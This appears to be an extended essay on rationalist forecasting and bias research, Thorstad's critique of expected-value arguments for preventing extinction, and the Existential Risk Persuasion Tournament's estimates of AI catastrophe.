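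In the first year, untrained volunteers working alone had an average Brier score of 0.40 in the middle weeks of a question, and those with probability training averaged 0.36. On yes-or-no questions, that is roughly the difference between always giving the actual outcome a probability of 55 per cent and always giving it 58. The gain is small but impressive for less than an hour's teaching, and it lasted for months. Later work on all four years of the tournament found improvements of 6 to 12 per cent among forecasters working alone. Trained forecasters were more accurate when they said they had used comparable past cases than when they cited any other principle from the course.

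Like the rationalist community, the tournament's volunteers were mostly male and highly educated, so similar training would probably help rationalists forecast similar events. But the tournament's questions stayed open for about a hundred days on average, after which forecasters could see how well they had done. Nobody can practise forecasting human extinction this way, and it has no obvious reference class to start from.

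### Intelligence and the bias blind spot

Whether a community of unusually clever people is less biased before any training, as rationalists might hope, depends on the bias and on how researchers test for it. A doctor can describe the same operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate. Someone who reads both descriptions can notice that they mean the same thing and answer consistently, and cleverer people should find this easier. Someone who reads only one has no inconsistency to notice. When experiments show each person only one version, framing, anchoring and conjunction effects have little to do with intelligence, according to *What intelligence tests miss*, an article published by the British Psychological Society. Most everyday decisions are also like this, since people rarely hear the same choice described twice.

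Intelligence seems to help especially little against myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of one's existing opinions. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) found that the size of this bias had very little relation to intelligence across many kinds of experiment. (Keith Stanovich has also advised CFAR.) This may be the bias that matters most on a subject as contentious as AI risk, and it can affect intelligent people as easily whether they are sceptics or rationalists.

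People also notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) asked people how prone they and others were to various biases. Those who did better on tests of thinking ability had, if anything, larger blind spots. The researchers also measured some of the biases directly and found that people who claimed to be less prone to them generally weren't, which suggests that the high scorers were not simply judging themselves accurately.

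*The New Yorker* covered this work under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, objected that the magazine had turned a finding about the blind spot into a claim that clever people are more biased in general. West and his colleagues had written that most biases are less common among people of higher ability. The correction is fair, but the finding is still awkward for rationalists, because it means that a person's sincere belief that she has corrected for her biases is poor evidence that she has. Outside measures such as forecasting scores are therefore much better evidence.

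### The replication crisis

Any course on bias also depends on the research behind it. In the 1990s, the psychologist John Bargh and his colleagues reported that words associated with old age make people walk slowly. The finding, now discredited, became the standard example of priming, in which a small cue changes behaviour without the person noticing. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch and found no effect. In a second experiment, the effect appeared only with experimenters who had been told to expect slow walking.

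Power posing had a similar history. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that, in a study of 42 people, holding an expansive posture for a couple of minutes changed participants' hormones and made them take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test with 200 participants in 2015. People said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and risk-taking didn't change. Carney later said she no longer believed the effect was real.

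The older findings about judgment have mostly replicated better. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated 13 psychology experiments with over six thousand people in 36 samples. Anchoring replicated strongly. So did a framing effect in which people choose differently when a researcher describes the same outcomes as lives saved or as lives lost, though it was smaller than in the original experiment. Two priming experiments, one using pictures of the American flag and the other pictures of money, did not replicate. Kahneman, who had praised priming research in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, later admitted that he had put too much faith in studies with too few participants.

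The priming failures don't weaken the case that human judgment is systematically biased, because that case never depended on priming. They do undermine a hope that drew some people to the subject, that a person who knew the right tricks could control hidden influences on her behaviour, since many of those influences didn't exist. The failures are also a lesson for the community about its own methods, because enthusiasts who prided themselves on weighing evidence had accepted surprising results from small samples, as had most of the psychologists who published them.

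### Gigerenzer's objection

An effect that replicates reliably may still not be a mistake in reasoning. Gigerenzer, who disputes the usual reading of the Linda problem, argues that psychologists often create the errors they report, either by presenting information in a confusing format or by judging people's answers against the wrong norm.

His best-known example is medical screening. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease. A test detects it in 90 per cent of those who have it, but also gives a positive result to 9 per cent of those who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to be ill? Many people, including many doctors, give an answer close to 90 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the correct figure is

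P(ill | positive) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9%

The same problem looks much easier when stated in what Gigerenzer calls natural frequencies. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive. Another 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. So 9 of the 98 people who test positive, or about 9 per cent, are ill. Nobody has to adjust for the rarity of the disease, because these counts already reflect it.

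Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested this in 1995 on a set of such problems. Participants reasoned correctly 16 per cent of the time with percentages and 46 per cent with natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis of two decades of similar experiments, by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, found that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4 to about 24 per cent. Format clearly matters a great deal and is easy to change. But about three-quarters of the answers in the meta-analysis were still wrong with natural frequencies, so format isn't the whole explanation.

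Gigerenzer's argument about norms is a more serious problem for the rationalists. On one long-standing view, a probability is how often something happens in a series of similar cases. A single event has no such frequency, so someone who gives it an odd probability hasn't broken any rule of probability theory. If that is right, psychologists can't call people biased for the probabilities they give to one-off events, and the rules don't apply to a rationalist's 20 per cent credence in extinction from AI.

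In *On the reality of cognitive illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky replied that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their work, and that they had shown years earlier that asking about frequencies could reduce the conjunction fallacy. But asking this way doesn't always remove the fallacy. In one of their experiments, some people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and others estimated how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word that ends in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, yet the average estimates were about 13 and 5, because words ending in "ing" are easier to think of.

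They also thought Gigerenzer's view of single events was too permissive. People act on their beliefs about such events, and inconsistent beliefs can lead to losses. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that two things will both happen, but only a 25 per cent chance that the second will. She should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if both happen, and to sell for 25 cents a ticket worth a dollar if the second does. Whatever happens, she loses at least 5 cents. This argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, doesn't rely on frequencies.

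The forecasting tournament is also hard to reconcile with the strictest version of Gigerenzer's position. Training made people measurably better at assigning probabilities to one-off events, such as Berlusconi leaving office in 2011, so Kahneman and Tversky seem to be right that such probabilities can be better or worse. But a sure-loss bet shows only that someone's probabilities are inconsistent, so it can't settle whether the probability of extinction from AI is one in a million or 90 per cent.

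Gigerenzer also defends heuristics on practical grounds, often citing a 2009 study in which Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 sophisticated ways of choosing investments with the rule of dividing money equally among the available assets. None of the 14 was consistently better. They needed estimates of future returns, and the errors in those estimates cancelled out the benefit of calculating. The inputs to an expected-value calculation about extinction are far less certain than stock returns. However, investors can check the equal-split rule against decades of prices, while no rule of thumb about extinction has a comparable record.

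### What rationalists concede

Scott Alexander raised doubts about the benefits of rationality training before CFAR existed. In a 2009 LessWrong post, "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great", he distinguished an intelligent person's ordinary good sense from the specialised techniques taught on the site. He thought the techniques had made his thinking clearer, but he saw little sign that they made people more successful. He suggested this was partly because people often fail to do what they know they should. CFAR's emphasis on motivation and planning makes more sense given this problem.

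One member, who had followed the community since its Overcoming Bias days, recalled that by 2014 CFAR workshop alumni routinely described the main benefit as socialising with each other. This is only one person's memory, but it would help explain how participants could become happier without any measured change in bias. The same writer thinks some modest practices have held up well. For example, many rationalist and effective altruist organisations choose staff partly by giving applicants a task of about three hours and marking it without knowing whose work it is. Blind marking hides the information that would bias the marker, so it doesn't require her to be any less biased.

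Alexander returned to the subject in 2017 with *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*. The skulls belong to earlier movements that tried to remake thought or society along rational lines and went badly wrong. He grants that the early days of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong had "a lot of" the faults that critics describe, and that the community is almost certainly still making terrible mistakes. But he rejects the idea that its members have never considered the obvious objections. He notes that they call themselves "aspiring rationalists", publish lists of their own errors and respect academic expertise (in one survey, about a fifth of those over 30 had PhDs). The first reader to comment complained that he had invented a weak critic to refute. Alexander answered that people really did make these criticisms. He was probably right, but the essay is still a reply to the weaker criticisms.

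He still hopes that constant checking has given the community "at least a tiny bit of a leg up" in finding out what is true. The puzzle about Jack, Anne and George provides a little evidence for this. In the 2012 LessWrong census, 46 per cent of respondents solved it, compared with 14 per cent in the experiment it came from. But LessWrong may attract people who like puzzles, and some respondents had probably seen this one before.

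No trial has tested whether training improves people's judgment about extinction. Coleman and colleagues came closest with a short lesson on expected value. People who took it gave lower estimates than those who hadn't, but there is no way to score the estimates, so nobody can say whether the lesson made them more or less accurate.

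## Thorstad's recalculation of the value of preventing extinction

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts expected value as the right guide for the sake of argument, and also assumes that future lives matter as much as present ones. He argues that the leading calculations of the value of preventing extinction are still far too high, because they leave out things that would make the future shorter or emptier. Thorstad was then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and the journal *Ethics* accepted the paper. His recalculation doesn't depend on his separate criticisms of the argument that AI systems will seek power and of the way effective altruists weigh evidence.

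### Bostrom's hundred million lives

The most famous of these calculations comes from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. One-millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so lowering the risk of extinction by that amount saves, in expectation,

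10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

This is a hundred million people, which Bostrom considered his most conservative estimate because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them gave him at least 10⁵² lives. Even if that number had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion people. (He printed the equivalent of 10²⁰ lives, but his inputs give 10³⁰.) He proposed, as a rule of thumb, that people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, but he accepted that other moral aims exist.

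### Risk per century

Bostrom's multiplication assumes that whoever prevents an extinction secures the whole billion years. Thorstad objects that humanity would have to survive every later danger too. He distinguishes period risk, the chance of extinction in a single period such as a century, from cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at some point over the whole stretch. If the risk is r in each of N centuries, the chance of surviving them all is

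(1 − r)ᴺ

and the cumulative risk is 1 minus this. A risk of 20 per cent a century leaves an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries and about two chances in ten billion of surviving a hundred.

A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long at a constant level of risk, r must satisfy

(1 − r)ᴺ = 10⁻⁸, with N = 10⁷

Taking logarithms gives r ≈ 18.4 / 10⁷, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. (Thorstad's working paper gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, a slip that doesn't affect his argument.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent, about a hundred thousand times higher. A seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, lasting through ages that nobody alive can influence.

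If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, people who survive this century can expect five centuries in total, counting this one. Bostrom's scenario has a billion lives per century, so cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 5 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸, or 50 lives, instead of a hundred million.

Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, replied to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* in the comments on the EA Forum. He agreed with the arithmetic but denied that Bostrom had made a mistake. Bostrom's calculation requires only a small chance that the risk will someday become very low, whether or not the project being evaluated lowers it. Ord thought such a chance plausible because the nautilus has survived for about 500 million years. This is weak evidence about humans, because the nautilus belongs to one of the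 longest-lived animal lineages and, unlike humans, doesn't invent weapons.

Dan Keys made the same reply with numbers in a comment on *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), a blog version of the argument that a user called Eevee reposted on the forum. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a billion. To raise the overall chance by 10⁻⁸, people would have to raise their chance of surviving the first thousand years from 1 to 1.01 per cent. That is ten thousand times the change Bostrom named, so his wording does make the task sound too easy, but it is still much easier than forcing the risk down to one in a million in every century.

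### Adding the other dangers

The cost of preventing one particular kind of extinction depends on what else might kill everyone. Thorstad shows this with a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion on preventing extinction from bioterrorism or laboratory leaks. They assumed the money would buy a relative cut of 1 per cent, so that a risk of 1 per cent would become 0.99 per cent. They also assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years if nothing went wrong, a total of 10¹⁶ years of life. With a biological risk of 0.01 per century, the cost of saving one year of life is

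$250 billion / (0.01 × 0.01 × 10¹⁶) = $0.25

Now suppose the total risk from all causes is 20 per cent in every century, and biological disasters account for one of those 20 percentage points. If the total risk per century is r, humanity completes an average of (1 − r) / r further centuries, which is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If the project cuts biological risk by 1 per cent in every century, the total falls to 19.99 per cent and the average rises to 4.0025. Ten billion people live 10¹² years in a century, so the project adds 0.0025 × 10¹², or 2.5 billion, years of life, at a cost of $100 each.

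Even this assumes that money spent today will keep reducing risk for ever. If the project lowers only this century's risk, it raises the chance of getting through the century from 80 to 80.01 per cent. The gain is 0.0001 × 5 × 10¹², or 500 million years of life, at $500 each. The difference between $0.25 and $500 comes from the length of the future, since averting a disaster this century now saves an average of five centuries instead of ten thousand.

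A risk of 1 in 100 is also near the top of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates. Their three methods gave results from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 600,000 per century. The table shows the results of the same formulas for lower risks, with the total risk set at 20 per cent in the last two columns.

| Biological extinction risk per century | Original cost per life-year | Risk falls in every century | Risk falls only in this century |
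|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $0.25 | $100 | $500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $25 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $250 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. If that person lives another fifty years, the cost is $100 per life-year, which Thorstad uses as his benchmark. The biosecurity project matches it only when the biological risk is high and its effects never fade. Ignoring any long-term benefits of the bed nets, as Thorstad does, also favours biosecurity.

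The project is more cost-effective if the world is safer. If biological disasters were the only danger and posed a 1 per cent risk per century, reducing this century's risk would cost $25 per life-year, a quarter of the benchmark. In this model, a high danger makes preventing any one disaster less valuable, because the survivors probably won't last long anyway. Yet people who want others to take extinction seriously usually argue that the danger is high.

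*High risk, low reward*, a companion paper by Thorstad, generalises this result. If each century is worth v and carries a constant risk r of extinction, cutting this century's total risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever r is. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is more likely to prevent extinction than halving it from 2 to 1, but survival is worth less when later centuries are riskier too, and the two effects cancel exactly. On these assumptions, no reduction in this century's risk can be worth more than one extra century of human life. A century is still worth a great deal, but a small fraction of one may be worth less than helping poor people now. Allowing later centuries to be better than this one raises the value, though not by much when risk is high. If value grows linearly, so that the hundredth century is a hundred times as good as the first, removing a tenth of a 20 per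 cent risk is worth half as much as the first century.

Ord had made a similar point about high risk in *The Precipice*. He does not think this justifies complacency, because the value falls only from "overwhelming" to "just large".

### A shrinking population

Bostrom assumes a constant population of one billion, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume ten billion. These figures are estimates of how many people the planet could support, and Thorstad points out that demographers expect far fewer. Women had more than five children each on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to stay the same size, and most rich countries have been below that for decades. Demographers are fairly confident that the world's population will peak by 2100, at no more than 11 or 12 billion, and then decline.

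Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever live, even without a disaster. Each generation would be about four-fifths the size of the one before, so all of them together would add up to only five times the first. A constant risk shortens the future in the same way. With 30 billion future people instead of 10¹⁶, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in extinction risk is worth 300 lives.

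Groups with high birth rates might eventually reverse the decline by becoming a larger share of the population. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and that the children of large families often have small ones. Others hope technology will make raising children easier, but washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. These are good reasons to expect a smaller population in 2200, but much weaker evidence about the next million years, during which birth rates could change many times. Ord doubts that the number of people the Earth could support is a good forecast in most situations, but thinks it is probably better than extending current trends for millions of years.

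Thorstad also examined a much more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which people begin to settle other stars within a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on health. Preventing extinction was the better use of the money if the later risk was below about 1.3 per cent a century. Thorstad changed the model so that each colony grew for a thousand years before sending out settlers, which slowed the expansion twentyfold. The risk then had to be below about 0.15 per cent a century. Because a guess about how colonies expand changes the threshold almost tenfold, neither version is a good basis for deciding how to spend the money.

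### The time of perils

Much of Thorstad's argument depends on the risk of extinction staying high, but many longtermists think it will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation is powerful enough to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control its technology. If humanity survives this period, the risk might drop to a very low level and stay there.

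*High risk, low reward* includes a calculation of how much this would help. Let the dangerous period last N centuries, with a risk r in each, and let S be the value of the future once the danger has passed. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is at most one century of human life. The part after it is the chance that the project prevents an extinction this century, f × r, multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest of the period and by the value of reaching safety. The table gives the result, in centuries of human life, for a project that removes a tenth of a 20 per cent risk.

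| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value of preventing extinction is very large only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do whatever she can to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die anyway, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

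Thorstad doesn't think anyone has given a good reason to expect a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If technology makes this century dangerous, more powerful technology should make later centuries worse. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting more as a single community. But China and India each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would be protecting less than seven times as many people as either of theirs. Such a government would help, but the risk has to fall by far more than a factor of seven.

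Leopold Aschenbrenner made an economic argument that people should spend more on safety as they get richer, because additional consumption does less for them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he notes that in Aschenbrenner's model consumption creates the danger, while most people worried about extinction blame new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since equipment that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

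Thorstad mentions the argument that matters most to rationalists only in a footnote. He says there that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk, but that the subject needs more space than he has. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an EA Forum essay, argues that nuclear war remains a danger for as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligence may be a danger that people face only once. If they survive it, a benign system might protect them from everything else.

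This gap is serious because anyone who thinks AI accounts for most of the risk has no reason to assume the same risk in every later century. But a single safe transition isn't enough, because the new system must also keep rival systems and all other dangers in check for an extremely long time. To illustrate how demanding that is, Thorstad notes that if one generation runs a 10 per cent risk, a hundred thousand later generations must run no risk at all to bring the average risk per generation down to one in a million. Ord praised this part of the paper and suggested a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to its share of a fixed risk budget.

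### How much a small credence is worth

Thorstad's critics don't have to be confident that such a future will arrive, because uncertainty about the risk makes a long future more likely than a middling estimate of the risk would imply. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. If that rate never changed, humanity would have one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high.

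Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the survival chances they imply, rather than the rates themselves. Humanity almost certainly dies out if Stern is right and has a 37 per cent chance of surviving if the rate is a tenth of his, so the average is about 18 per cent, nearly all of which comes from the lower rate. Averaging the rates would instead give 0.055 per cent, and a survival chance of only 0.4 per cent.

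The same effect lowers the cost per year of life in the biosecurity example. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all risk disappears after this century, and that otherwise it stays at 20 per cent. Cutting this century's biological risk from 1 to 0.99 per cent then saves about 0.0001 × 0.1 × 10¹⁶ = 10¹¹ years of life, at about $2.50 each instead of $500. A 1 in 500 chance would be enough to match the $100 benchmark. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk disappears after ten centuries instead of one, the cost is about $18.

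None of these probabilities is tiny, and the calculation doesn't depend on space settlement or digital minds, although it does assume that ten billion people will live on Earth for a million years. It is the best reply to Thorstad's argument about background risk, but it needs a reason for choosing 10 per cent. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50, the writer answered that it was a subjective judgment. Thorstad had complained about this habit in the comments on *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, writing that "assignments of probability are not arguments".

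He is right, but the complaint applies to him too. To keep the cost above $100, a critic must be more than 99.8 per cent sure that the risk won't vanish after this century. Doubts about the existing arguments for a safe future don't justify that much confidence, particularly if the critic has set aside the argument about AI.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, takes the reply much further in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He supposes there is only a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and only a 10 per cent chance that nothing else kills humanity first, which together make preventing extinction a hundred times less valuable. But if Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² lives has even a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸. Lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ would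 then save an expected 10²⁸ lives, or 10²⁶ after dividing by a hundred. Thorstad's point about falling birth rates might reduce this by another factor of a hundred, but that makes no practical difference either.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion would be much the same if nearly every input were wrong. If the risk reduction were multiplied by another 10⁻¹⁰, the answer would still be more people than have ever lived. Pascal's mugging, a case Yudkowsky named, is so troubling because it also relies on a calculation that recommends the same action whatever the evidence shows. In a version Bostrom published in 2009, the mugger promises Pascal a reward for his wallet instead of threatening harm, and raises the offer whenever Pascal doubts him. However unlikely Pascal thinks it is that the mugger is telling the truth, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet the better bet.

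One proposed solution is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises. Hanson suggested that a stranger is very unlikely to have power over an enormous number of people, so the chance that he does should fall roughly in proportion to the number he claims. But Yudkowsky argued that someone who followed this rule strictly would refuse to believe she could affect that many people even after seeing overwhelming evidence.

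*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* rejects all solutions of this kind. It argues that the probability would have to fall as fast as the value rises, and that even slight doubt about whether it does will restore the huge expected value. But the mugger could use the same argument on Pascal. The essay also suggests that the future might contain infinitely many happy minds, in which case any chance of bringing them about outweighs every finite good. One reader pointed out that if an infinite outcome has some chance of following from one action, it has some chance of following from every other action too, so all actions have infinite expected value and comparing them gives no guidance.

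Fanaticism, in philosophy, is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good that is certain. It is harder to reject than it looks. Suppose a donor will always accept a 1 per cent relative cut in her chance of success if the benefit becomes a million times greater. Each trade seems sensible, but after about 4,600 of them, her chance of success has fallen from near certainty to 10⁻²⁰.

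She could refuse by ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off, but then she would also ignore real dangers made up of many small risks. A driver who ignored every risk below one in a million would never fasten her seat belt for a short trip, however many short trips she made. She could instead put an upper limit on how good any outcome can be, but then saving another billion people would be worth almost nothing once the population was large enough. Most people would still sooner accept one of these uncomfortable options than let a billion people die for the sake of a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and it isn't obvious that they are wrong.

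Yudkowsky's own answer is that the probability of disaster from AI isn't small, but a donor also needs to know how likely her money is to prevent the disaster, and how likely a vast future is to follow if it does. A single donation, like a single vote, may have only a minute chance of making the difference. That is acceptable when the donations together have a reasonable chance of working. It is a problem when even a whole movement's efforts look worthwhile only because of an extremely unlikely and extremely large future. Ord thought Thorstad would have done better to press this point. He believes the published estimates are roughly right as averages, but that much of the estimated value comes from the far end of the range of possibilities, and he grants there may be a decent case against comparing such options by their averages.

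### Counting only people now alive

Ord notes that some people think the near-term danger is high enough to justify action without counting future generations. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, with forty years left each, the biosecurity project's cut in risk from 1 to 0.99 per cent saves 32 million years of life in expectation, at about $7,800 each. That is nearly eighty times the cost of the best global health work. But many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars when they assess public spending, so the project would be very good value by their usual standards. If the biological risk is 1 in 10,000, the cost rises to about $780,000 per year of life, well above what those governments consider good value.

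The figures for AI could be much more favourable. If $250 billion lowered the near-term risk of extinction by a full percentage point, say from 10 per cent to 9, it would save 80 million living people in expectation, at about $3,100 each. That is less than GiveWell's $5,000, and it does not depend on the risk in later centuries. Bostrom's one-millionth of a percentage point would save only 80 living people in expectation. If only living people are counted, whether preventing extinction is a better use of money than fighting malaria or poverty depends on how likely extinction is in the next few decades and how much of that risk money can remove.

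## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the worth of extinction probabilities

The most thorough attempt to estimate the probability of human extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. FRI, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or existential risk in general. The organisers hoped that by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill with probabilities, the two groups would produce better forecasts than either could alone.

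### How the tournament worked

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours' work a week over three or four months. Participants forecast first alone and then in teams, where they argued, wrote up their reasons and revised their forecasts. The organisers also gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

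It is hard to reward accurate forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the prize. A few months before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, partly because forecasters learn so slowly whether they were right. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the best guessers scored highest. The method assumes that careful people tend to arrive near the truth, so the way to predict their answers is to work out the truth yourself. Researchers have had good results with it on questions such as the effects of Covid policies. Where there is little evidence, though, it may mostly reward people for knowing their fellow participants.

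The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. In a post written with FRI, Rose Hadshar gives these median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
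| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But the superforecasters still thought AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to wipe out humanity, though only half as likely to cause a catastrophe. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

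Participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts gave lower estimates than the rest. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters at this task and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts. This would support the lower estimates if people who are good at guessing opinions are also good at predicting the future. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters also outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them already knew how their colleagues thought.

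The experts weren't a random sample of their professions either. According to figures readers discussed under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, FRI's summary of the results, 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, and one reader suggested that people willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to the idea. Another pointed to a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament, in which people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought the format would affect experienced forecasters less, which is likely, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

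### Why months of argument changed so few minds

Both sides had money to gain by persuading the other, but neither changed its views much. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander noticed that they agreed closely wherever past data could guide them, as on global warming or how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, where there were no similar past events to count.

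Several participants blamed the format. They argued in comment threads with teammates they knew only by username, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread everyone too thinly over 59 questions. He met no one with real expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters told him that recent progress in AI was hype like they had seen before. His main success was with a person who thought no AI could understand causality. He recommended the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject to that person.

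Alexander had previously put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent. He granted that the tournament was close to an ideal test, since it combined experts, proven forecasters and decent incentives, and he asked whether he was obliged to adopt its answer. He lowered his estimate only to between 20 and 25 per cent, still several times the experts' median, mainly because McCluskey's account made the sceptics' arguments sound weak. That account is thin support for so large a disagreement, as McCluskey had seen only a fraction of the participants and was on Alexander's side of the question. But deferring to the panel would still have left Alexander to decide which half to follow, since its two halves disagreed by a factor of eight.

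In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the tournament's organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, say the stalemate would be puzzling if participants were updating by Bayes' rule on whatever clues they could find. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when events won't prove them wrong for decades. In support of this, the organisers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. But this pattern would also appear if the danger were small now and large later, as the believers think.

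### The adversarial collaboration

Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were very worried about AI. Most of the worried group came through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well.

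The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The sceptics had little to do with even the small fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4. So ignorance of the arguments explains little of the disagreement, at least among people like these.

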